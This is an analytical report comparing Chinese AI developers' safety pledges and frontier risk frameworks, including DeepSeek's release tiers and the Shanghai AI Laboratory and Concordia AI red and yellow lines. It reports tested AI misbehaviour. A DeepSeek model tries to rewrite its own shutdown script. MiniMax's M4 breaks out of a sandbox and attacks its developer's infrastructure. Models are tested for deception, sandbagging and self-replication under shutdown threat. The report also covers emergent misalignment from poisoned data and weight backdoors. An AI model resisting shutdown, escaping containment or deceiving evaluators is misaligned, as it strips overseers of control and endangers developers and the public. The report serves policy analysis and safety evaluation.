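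South Korea does not appear close to legally requiring developers to stop. In September, as American companies debated slowing down, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon argued in an interview for responsible development over controls on its pace; the interview ran under a headline that South Korea had no room to slow down (서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026)). If Naver trains a model large enough for Article 32 to apply, it will have to assess and reduce the model's risks and report to the minister, but under the duties described so far it could still decide for itself whether to release the model.

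## Chinese developers and the industry pledge of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a short joint pledge. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and a ByteDance subsidiary. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories. By METR's count, no Chinese company had published its own framework a year later, so the pledge was the nearest equivalent. DeepSeek published its own framework, a risk policy, on 3 December 2026, but it was no longer on the company's website the next day.

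The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which organised the pledge, takes guidance from China's industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the pledge. It is voluntary, but a Chinese company would probably take it more seriously than a purely private initiative.

### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six commitments. Each company promises to name a leader for AI safety, set up a specialist team and have red teams test its models before release or update. Tests of large models give priority to reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

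The companies' security commitments are to look for data poisoning (deliberate corruption of training data), encrypt operational data and regularly test their infrastructure by simulating break-ins. They also promise to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks. The last commitment is to study risks in new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The pledge does not mention biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which are the standard dangers in American frameworks.

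| Provision | Nearest promise in the pledge | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping commitment | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" and test models before release | Any consequence if a model fails |
| Internal-deployment rules | Manage risks throughout development and deployment | Any condition for use by the company's own staff |
| Misalignment criteria | Study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | A test, a threshold and a response |
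| Weight-security tiers | Test infrastructure and encrypt operational data | Any mention of model weights or grades of protection |
| External review | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" | A named reviewer, an audit or a right of access |

A risk baseline could work like a capability threshold, but each company sets its own, need not publish it, and does not have to hold back a model that does not meet it. Only three of the 17 signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have also accepted the Seoul commitment to withhold a dangerous model. The other 14 have not promised this in either text.

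The Chinese pledge includes "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" but does not specify what those measures are. This commitment matters because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

### The revision of July 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of research institutions with government backing, presented a revised text in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) (China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework) leaves the first five commitments almost unchanged and adds a seventh, on international cooperation. The sixth now includes a promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios", but the reference to "uncontrollable elements" is gone. The revision is therefore slightly stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control.

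The revised pledge still has no thresholds, although CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) draws this contrast, quoting the founding document, and describes the pledge as only slightly expanded. The paper also found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, which would make it hard for the association to check whether companies complied.

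Elmgren and colleagues found DeepSeek's absence from this second round of commitments notable. A reader replied that no company had yet signed the second round, which was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge. The absence is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had lost interest.

CAICT said it would promote the revised commitments through disclosure and testing, and it had already begun to test models. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The pledge does not require this kind of outside testing. Most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so the public usually cannot tell which company has a problem.

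### Two readings of "AI safety"

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer (2025) saw the pledge as convergence with the West. The Chinese and Seoul texts both include red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and safety teams within companies. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

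He also saw a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI summit in 2023. The alliance's earlier recommendations and pledge, in 2019 and 2020, had contributed to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new pledge might likewise lead to regulation, or to more Chinese companies accepting the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not accepted them in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

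Singer acknowledged that the Seoul text focuses on red lines and what companies do when they reach them, while the Chinese text covers data and infrastructure in more detail. He suggested that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for AI as a source of growth.

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned against assuming that both sides mean the same thing by "safety". The Chinese term in the pledge, 人工智能安全, covers both safety and security, and official usage extends it to political security and control of content. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released a standard that illustrates this usage. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to the standard.

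Under this standard, developers red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they update every month. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's recommended some programmes alongside official ones.

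The wording of the pledge supports this warning. It commits companies to red-teaming without naming the dangers to look for, so a company could arguably comply by testing only for political content, without checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Singer describes the exercises as a way to identify severe threats, which fits the Seoul text better than the Chinese one.

But the standard does not show that the signatories ignore catastrophic risks. A company can test for both kinds of danger, and the China Media Project accepts that some of the 31 risks match international concerns. In a later, more guarded article, Singer, Elmgren and Guest still described the pledge as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments, but judged frontier safety a secondary priority in China, after AI development and economic growth. What companies test for and publish is better evidence than the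 disputed term.

### What the companies have disclosed

Chinese developers have published little about the safety of individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Only nine of those results were available by launch. Companies may have tested other models privately. The figures suggest that the pledge's promise of transparency has had limited effect, but without the same count for American companies, they do not show how large the difference between the countries is.

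DeepSeek's best-known disclosure before its 2026 policy was a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It reported safety tests of the R1 and V3 models, using standard benchmarks and DeepSeek's own methods, and found that open models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek was the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. Peer review gave the findings some outside scrutiny, but the paper appeared about eight months after R1's release, too late to affect the decision to release the model. The paper reported test results and contained none of the five provisions.

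Around the same time, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had also evaluated frontier risks without publishing the results. Experts said that Chinese companies keep such results private to avoid damaging market confidence, while American companies publish theirs partly to help raise money. If so, the amount of testing Chinese companies publish is a poor measure of how much they do.

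The other large developers have disclosed particular safety measures but no framework that is publicly known:

- Alibaba had not published a framework by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute found it more open than its Chinese peers about its models' misaligned tendencies, and reported that both the team behind its Qwen models and the company's security team work on safety.
- Tencent, like Alibaba, has announced that it will reduce its advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing their weights.
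- Baidu signed the pledge but had no framework by METR's count in December 2025. Whether it has published one since is unclear.
- Moonshot has limited Kimi's offensive cyber abilities, according to an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation.
- MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

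MiniMax's account of M4 also shows why rules for internal use matter. During testing and training, the company found that the model could break out of a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax sensibly strengthened its internal systems in response, but this does not tell outsiders what it would do if the next model were more dangerous. As a later signatory of the Seoul commitments, MiniMax has also promised to publish a framework that would explain this.

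### DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, which users can access only through a company's own service. A model can therefore be in different tiers for different risks.

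| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing its weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without external filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented margin of safety |

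Suppose the strongest open-weight model solved 40% of a set of hacking tests and the leading closed models solved 70%. A DeepSeek model that solved 35% would be L1, one that solved 50% would be L2, and one that solved 75% would be L3. These numbers are illustrative, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out.

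DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies release. If a rival published a dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker one in L1 and publish it without a red-line analysis. Google's allowance for rivals' public models has a similar weakness. DeepSeek's red lines should limit this problem at the higher tiers, because they do not change when competitors' models improve.

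DeepSeek's policy goes much further than the pledge does on stopping. DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026). It may instead pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026). This applies both to open weights and to DeepSeek's own online services. DeepSeek also assesses models during training, but if the results are bad, it plans to adjust the data, training methods or monitoring rather than stop training.

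DeepSeek also has criteria for misaligned models, though they are imprecise. It defines loss of control to include deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) highlights that DeepSeek considers whether a model tends to deceive people as well as whether it can. Loss of control has the same tiers and release conditions as the other dangers, so this provision counts as present and goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

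The other three provisions are weaker or missing. The policy applies to published weights and online services, not to use by DeepSeek's own staff. DeepSeek promises to protect its model weights from theft, but 程 describes no tiers of protection. The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams across the company and may invite outside experts when necessary (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). DeepSeek keeps its evaluators separate from the teams that manage releases, but it does not promise an outside audit or publication of the full analysis behind an L3 decision.

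DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, and the results came out on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The higher figure matters more for open weights, because people who download the model do not get the filters on DeepSeek's servers. Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek used for its red lines, so a blind spot in that framework could affect both the policy and the outside assessment.

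It is unclear whether the policy still applies. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies users had saved. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or taken it down for revision. The state-run Global Times still presented it as an example of responsible practice the following week, which suggests the authorities had not objected to it.

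## The model framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. They published version 1.0 in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. DeepSeek took its red lines from the framework, which is the Chinese document closest in content to the American ones. The framework treats deception and loss of control as dangers to test for, and recommends suspending work on a model whose risks are unacceptable. But it was written for other developers to adopt, and it binds none of them.

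AI45Lab, the project's website, lists the framework's six parts as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer first works out how a model could cause severe harm and which outcomes would be unacceptable. It then tests the model, judges how serious the risk is, adds safeguards and makes particular people responsible for the process. The framework divides the dangers into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks, such as several AI agents colluding in a fraud.

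### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

A red line in the framework is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning of one. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for models with downloadable weights.

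The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which argues that safety should advance in step with capability, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and a model above it would need stricter safety measures. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose. The paper presents yellow lines as a way to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's, so some of the resemblance to American frameworks is deliberate.

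The two lines divide models into three zones. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on the laboratory's own tests, explains what each zone permits.

| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red line | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
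| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

A model gets a separate zone for each danger, so it can be green for cyberattacks and yellow for persuasion. In version 2.0, the yellow-zone measures include checking who the users are, restricting prompts and answers, and overseeing where and how customers deploy the model. Tse and colleagues point out that all of these depend on the developer controlling access to the model. This is a serious limitation in China, where many leading developers publish their models' weights, and it is the main reason the companion exists.

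### How the framework judges risk

An unacceptable outcome is hard to use as a test, because nobody wants to wait for it to happen. The authors therefore work backwards from the outcome to concrete scenarios that could lead to it, using three factors that they call E-T-C:

- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model operates, including its users, the rules that apply and the oversight available.
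- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It may be a criminal, a human error or a misaligned model.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the scenario to work if nobody adds further safeguards. The authors pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which do most to determine whether the harm is possible at all.

Suppose a model can find flaws in software and write working attacks. While vetted staff use it on an isolated server, the most likely threat sources are the model itself and staff mistakes. If the company then sells access to anonymous customers, criminals also become a threat source and oversight gets harder. The model could then move from the green zone to the yellow one, even though its abilities have not changed.

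Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also depends on where people use a model, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical levels depend mainly on what the model can do. The Chinese approach is arguably more realistic, since a dangerous ability does little harm where nobody can use it. But a company that wanted to avoid the yellow zone could describe its deployment environment optimistically, and an outsider would find that description harder to check than a test score.

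### The five provisions

The framework clearly has two of the five provisions, each with a trigger and a response. The other three are incomplete or unsettled in the accounts that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published.

| Provision | What the authors describe | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping commitment | Suspension of development, deployment or both in the red zone | Present, as a recommendation |
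| Internal-deployment rules | Risk analysis before development, before deployment and afterwards | Partial, with no separate check before staff use a model |
| Misalignment criteria | Red lines for loss of control, with tests for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research | Present, as a recommendation |
| Weight-security tiers | Stronger security measures once a model passes a yellow line | Unsettled, because the accounts name no graded levels for weights |
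| External review | Risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability inside the company | Unsettled, because these are all internal |

The stopping rule covers more dangers than G42's, which applies only to biology and cybersecurity, and Shanghai AI Lab describes no exception for what competitors do. But the phrase "development and/or deployment" lets the developer choose whether to stop one or both. A company could withhold a red-zone model from the public but keep training it, even if the danger was that the model might escape during training. Tse and colleagues describe the red zone more loosely still, as calling for "extraordinary measures such as development and deployment restrictions". Such restrictions might let work continue within limits, although they do recommend suspending the release of open-weight models.

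The framework goes further on misalignment than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It is also more specific than Google's because the laboratory names both tests and zones. An outsider can therefore at least see what kind of evidence would count.

The gap on internal use matters more in the yellow zone than in the red zone, where a suspension of development would also cover a model that only employees had used. In the yellow zone, controlled deployment might limit what staff do with a model, or only what customers do. The difference would be important for a company that had an agent working on the company's code months before release.

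It is unclear from the accounts published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI whether the framework grades its security by type of attacker, as RAND's levels do, or whether it requires an outside audit. Concordia AI does recommend audits in the companion for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones.

### The tests of July 2025

In its first report, Shanghai AI Lab applied version 1.0 of the framework to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese (from DeepSeek and Alibaba), nine were American (from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and one was French (from Mistral). The lab found that none had crossed a red line.

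| Danger | What the tests looked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception and scheming | Statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, made under pressure; deliberately poor performance in an evaluation | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | A model that appears to share its developers' aim during development but secretly pursues another | No model past the yellow line |
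| Self-replication | An agent that sets up a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large shifts in the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Mostly yellow |
| Cyberattacks | Solving hacking puzzles; going from a software flaw to a working attack alone | No model past the yellow line |
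| Biological and chemical dangers | Fixing faulty laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion | Groups of agents that work together to defraud a target | No zone assigned |

The laboratory defines self-replication as an agent copying its weights, its application code and the software environment it needs, and then getting the copy running. A model could fail at this because it was bad at system administration, even if it was just as inclined to try. A green result is therefore reassuring about what the model could do when it was tested, but is little evidence of its tendencies.

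The models that reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is consistent with the concern that these dangers grow with general ability.

The "mostly green" result also partly reflects which models the laboratory chose, since it included small ones to study how risk varies with size. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require several steps and tools, Meta's smallest model scored 4.9% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2%. DeepSeek's R1, the best of the Chinese models, scored 50.3%. A model that fails 95% of such tasks is unlikely to be able to set up a copy of itself on another computer, so a regulator can learn very little about the risks of frontier models from its green rating.

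The label "uncontrolled AI research" could mislead a reader who knows the American frameworks. Google and Anthropic set thresholds for models that speed up or automate AI research. The laboratory's 2025 test looked for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides an aim of its own during training. A model could double the pace of research and still be rated green on this test if it did not hide such an aim. The 2025 result therefore does not show that the tested models were below the American thresholds for automated research.

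The framework would have made the most practical difference on persuasion. "Most" of 18 models means at least ten, and only five of the 18 were proprietary, so at least five models in the yellow zone already had weights that anyone could download. The framework advises controlled deployment for that zone, which was no longer possible for those models. Either the yellow line for persuasion is too low to guide real decisions, or developers had released several models more freely than the framework would recommend. The result is compatible with both explanations, and the laboratory's summary of the findings did not recommend withdrawing any model.

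The laboratory was more cautious about biology and chemistry. It could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and said that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling (working out who might attempt an attack, and how). It noticed that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. It did not assign collusion a zone because collusion depends on how multiple systems interact, not only on what one model can do.

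### The tests of February 2026

The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Eight of the 13 came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. None came from DeepSeek this time. The report updates the tests for five of the seven dangers, but not for biology and chemistry or for collusion.

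Training a model on a small amount of bad data in one area can make it dishonest in many areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Liu and colleagues' most striking result, contamination of 1–5% was enough to trigger it. Reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty scores only marginally. A developer could therefore make a model deceptive without intending to, and a modest clean-up of the data might not fix it.

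For uncontrolled AI research, Liu and colleagues kept the test for deceptive alignment and added two experiments on agents that change as they work:

- In the first, agents built up memories of past tasks and made or reused their own software tools. Some learned unsafe shortcuts or passed on harmful tools, which the laboratory calls "misevolution". Reminding the agents about safety gave only superficial protection.
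- In the other, the laboratory watched agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The concern was that they would absorb bad habits from what other agents posted. The early evidence was mildly encouraging, since taking part did not necessarily make them less safe.

The first of these experiments shows a weakness in any framework that tests a model only once, before release. An agent that passes may behave differently after weeks of collecting memories and tools. Monitoring after deployment, which the Chinese framework recommends even in the green zone, could catch the change.

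The new self-replication test placed agents with limited resources under repeated threat of shutdown to see whether they would spread copies of themselves or take up more computing resources in order to survive. This scenario is closer than a plain request to copy files to the fear behind most discussions of loss of control. But it is artificial, and a model that acts to survive under constant threats might not do so in ordinary work.

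In cybersecurity, the laboratory expanded its main test of autonomous attacks to 32 environments, 17 of them new. It reports that, on separate hacking puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and moderately hard ones but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis of compiled software. When a first attempt failed, the models usually could not find the mistake and try something else.

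That ceiling lasted less than seven months, until OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Liu and colleagues had given the speed of progress as a reason for updating their tests, citing METR's estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time doubles about every seven months. At that rate, that length would have grown about 2.7-fold between the end of their tests in January and early December. The February results are much more useful as a record of method than as a guide to current models.

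The second report is also less useful than the first for applying the framework. The 2025 summary table had a column for risk zones, but the 2026 table does not. The 2026 abstract and introduction describe worrying behaviour without placing any model in the green, yellow or red zone. A developer that accepted the framework would need to know its model's zone, because the zone determines whether it may deploy the model.

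The laboratory instead gave more attention to remedies. For example, it trained models to resist persuasion by other models, which reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62.36% without weakening their general abilities. This could protect an AI agent that negotiates with other agents, but it is not evidence that people would be harder to manipulate.

### Who has accepted it

Two Chinese companies have a documented connection with the framework, and neither connection amounts to a promise to follow all of it.

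DeepSeek came closest to adopting the framework when it used the red lines in its December 2026 policy. But it used its own tiers instead of the framework's yellow lines, and it is unclear whether the policy still applies. Z.ai staff helped write the companion document, which adopts the red and yellow lines for open-weight releases. That document is written as advice to developers in general, so helping to write it does not by itself commit Z.ai to the main framework.

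A Tsinghua University web page lists the July 2025 report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name any. Even if this is true, a safety institute that adopts a testing method does not commit to withholding a model. The laboratory could have shown how the framework works by applying it to one of its own Intern models before release, but neither list of tested models includes one.

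The framework has so far produced a form of outside testing. The laboratory names the models it tests, whereas CAICT keeps most of its reported results anonymous. The laboratory has also tested models from companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot that had published no framework at the time. But the models were already available, so the findings came too late to affect their release, and the framework gives the laboratory no power to make a company respond.

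Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it said its risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The platform uses its own measures, so these models had not necessarily crossed one of the framework's red lines. A developer bound by the framework would still have had good reason to check which zone its models were in.

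The framework makes it hard to argue that Chinese researchers have overlooked deception or loss of control, or see no need for rules about stopping. Researchers at a government-backed laboratory have recommended such rules since July 2025 and have tested leading Chinese models for these dangers. The companies that make those models have been slower to commit to following the advice.

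## Z.ai's framework for open-weight models and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become unusually good at hacking. Tse and colleagues cite this delay as an example of how to release a powerful open-weight model. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, a companion to the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Z.ai was therefore not applying the new framework when it withheld the weights.

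### Lower thresholds for open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can accept a more capable model because its filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

This conclusion comes from applying the main framework's three factors, which are deployment environment, threat sources and enabling capability. An open-weight model could be deployed anywhere from a hospital to a criminal's computer. Its threat sources range from ordinary users, who can only copy published tricks for getting past a model's refusals, to teams with nearly as much skill and money as the developer. A single skilled team can also remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for anyone to download.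 To judge the enabling capability, developers should consider what a well-resourced team could get out of the weights through further training, which may be far more than the released model does when asked.

Suppose a company would restrict a closed model once it could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks. An open-weight model that solves only 45 at release might solve 60 after a skilled team has trained it for a month, so its developer should treat it as having already reached the threshold. These figures are illustrative, because Tse and colleagues do not specify how much lower the threshold should be for open-weight models.

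The framework also adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. A model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if software makers had fixed enough flaws. This is sensible, but it makes the thresholds harder for an outsider to check, because a developer that wanted to publish could always argue that open weights help defenders, and the framework contains no measure of resilience that would settle the question.

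The three zones also work differently for open weights:

- In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided the risk remains broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has maliciously altered.
- In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release. It might give vetted researchers access first, or offer the model through its own service while it decides about the weights.
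- In the red zone, it suspends or postpones the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

If a developer discovers after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend its release and can only work with hosting platforms and others to limit the damage.

### The five provisions

| Provision | What Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
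| Stopping commitment | Suspend release in the red zone, pending re-evaluation | Present for release, as a recommendation |
| Internal-deployment rules | Nothing specific to use by the developer's own staff | Missing |
| Misalignment criteria | Loss-of-control red lines taken from the main framework | Present by reference, as a recommendation |
| Weight-security tiers | Nothing on theft before release | Missing |
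| External review | A third-party audit if a release exceeds the best closed models | Present for some models, as a recommendation |

Z.ai's framework has no rules for internal use, probably because it focuses on the decision to publish a model. But a model can do damage before that decision. MiniMax's M4 model, for example, attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing and training.

### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

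Tse and colleagues list misuse and accidents among the risks of open release but deliberately omit loss of control, because they want to cover only dangers that publishing the weights makes worse and see "no substantial evidence" that loss of control is one of them. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. However, the red lines they adopt include loss of control, so a developer that followed the framework would still suspend the release of a model that crossed that line.

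Some evidence supports this reasoning. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts recent escapes from test environments, including cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, so closed development does not prevent this kind of failure. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internal workings, which could help them detect deception.

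But some evidence supports the other side. Concordia AI found in tests that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script much more often without the provider's filters, which downloaded copies lack. This result comes from only one model in an artificial test, but it suggests that open release can make at least one kind of resistance to control more common.

Open release could also matter because anyone with the weights can train the model further without the developer noticing. Shanghai AI Laboratory found in February that training on a small share of bad data could make a model dishonest in many areas. Tse and colleagues classify much of this as accidents, although the risks they describe are effectively loss-of-control risks. They warn that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless, and that a flaw such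 as an ability to game monitoring could spread to many products built on the same model.

Publishing a model's weights also means that no single party can shut down every copy, although each user can still switch off their own.

The omission looks premature, although its practical effect is limited mainly to models that have not reached the red line. The framework explains in detail how open release makes misuse easier and recommends testing deliberately altered versions of a model, citing examples from biology and cybersecurity. A developer could follow that advice without checking whether an altered version would be more inclined to deceive people. Tse and colleagues do make one useful recommendation about deception: developers should disclose whether they monitor a model's full reasoning or only its final answers.

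### Audits and internal governance

Tse and colleagues think the amount of outside review a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. If it is better, they recommend the most intensive testing before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. If it is about as good, they recommend standardised tests and shared safety guidance. If it is much weaker, they think it needs only lighter measures, such as simplified tests and self-governance by the community.

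In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the best closed models at finding known security flaws but was far behind them at building attacks. Whether it needed an audit would depend on which result was used, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them. Comparison with closed models can also understate the danger, because those models usually have filters and restrictions that a downloaded model lacks.

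The framework addresses one weakness of such comparisons. If each developer considers only how much its own model adds to existing danger, many small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and consider whether to change the threshold for release.

They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states, since an attacker will have the same access once the weights are published. This is a demanding standard for testing a model, but they don't recommend regular checks on whether the developer has followed the framework, which Anthropic and G42 both promise, or ask the developer to publish the audit.

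On internal governance, Tse and colleagues mostly collect other people's proposals, including a committee for open-source releases, security assessments before release, internal audits and emergency plans. They consider these necessary but not sufficient, because a developer's committee has no authority over the people who alter or host its model. They therefore want hosting services and other downstream companies to have similar processes. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm. They also don't name anyone at Z.ai who would decide which zone a model is in, whereas DeepSeek's policy gives its ethics committee a role in approving releases.

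### Security for weights that will become public

Graded protection against theft loses its point once a developer publishes the weights, but before then someone with access to them could still cause serious harm:

- A thief could take the decision out of the developer's hands. Suspending the release of a red-zone model achieves little if a criminal group already has a copy.
- The stolen version might be more dangerous than the one the developer meant to publish, because it might not have been through safety training yet.
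- Defenders would lose the head start that a staged release is supposed to give them.
- An intruder could alter the weights instead of copying them. A hidden backdoor would then reach everyone who downloaded the model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

GLM-5.3's training tasks and methods are also worth stealing, not only its weights. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains came from further training. A thief with enough computing power who took only the tasks and methods might be able to turn the public model into something close to GLM-5.3.

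Weight-security tiers therefore still make sense for open-weight developers, but they should depend on how long the weights need to stay secret as well as what the model can do. If a green-zone model is due for release in a week, a thief gains a week at most, and RAND's level 2 might well be enough. A red-zone model may have to stay secret indefinitely, so it needs the same protection as an equally dangerous closed model. A developer could tie its security tiers to the zones and protect every model against tampering.

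Concordia AI and Z.ai do not propose such a scheme. They mention cybersecurity protections only when describing what European rules require of some developers. They also do not explain how Z.ai meets its Seoul commitment to secure unreleased weights.

### Whether the framework binds Z.ai

The framework carries Z.ai's name, and three of its eight listed contributors work for the company, but it is a set of recommendations rather than a company policy. It uses phrases such as "we recommend" and "developers should", and Z.ai does not promise anywhere in it to assign its own models to zones, publish the results or suspend a release.

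Z.ai's Seoul commitments go further on these points. The November document came about 21 months after the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, and it is the closest thing to one that Z.ai is known to have published. It sets no thresholds for Z.ai's own models, so it hardly fulfils those commitments. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of what the company is willing to do.

### The launch of GLM-5.3

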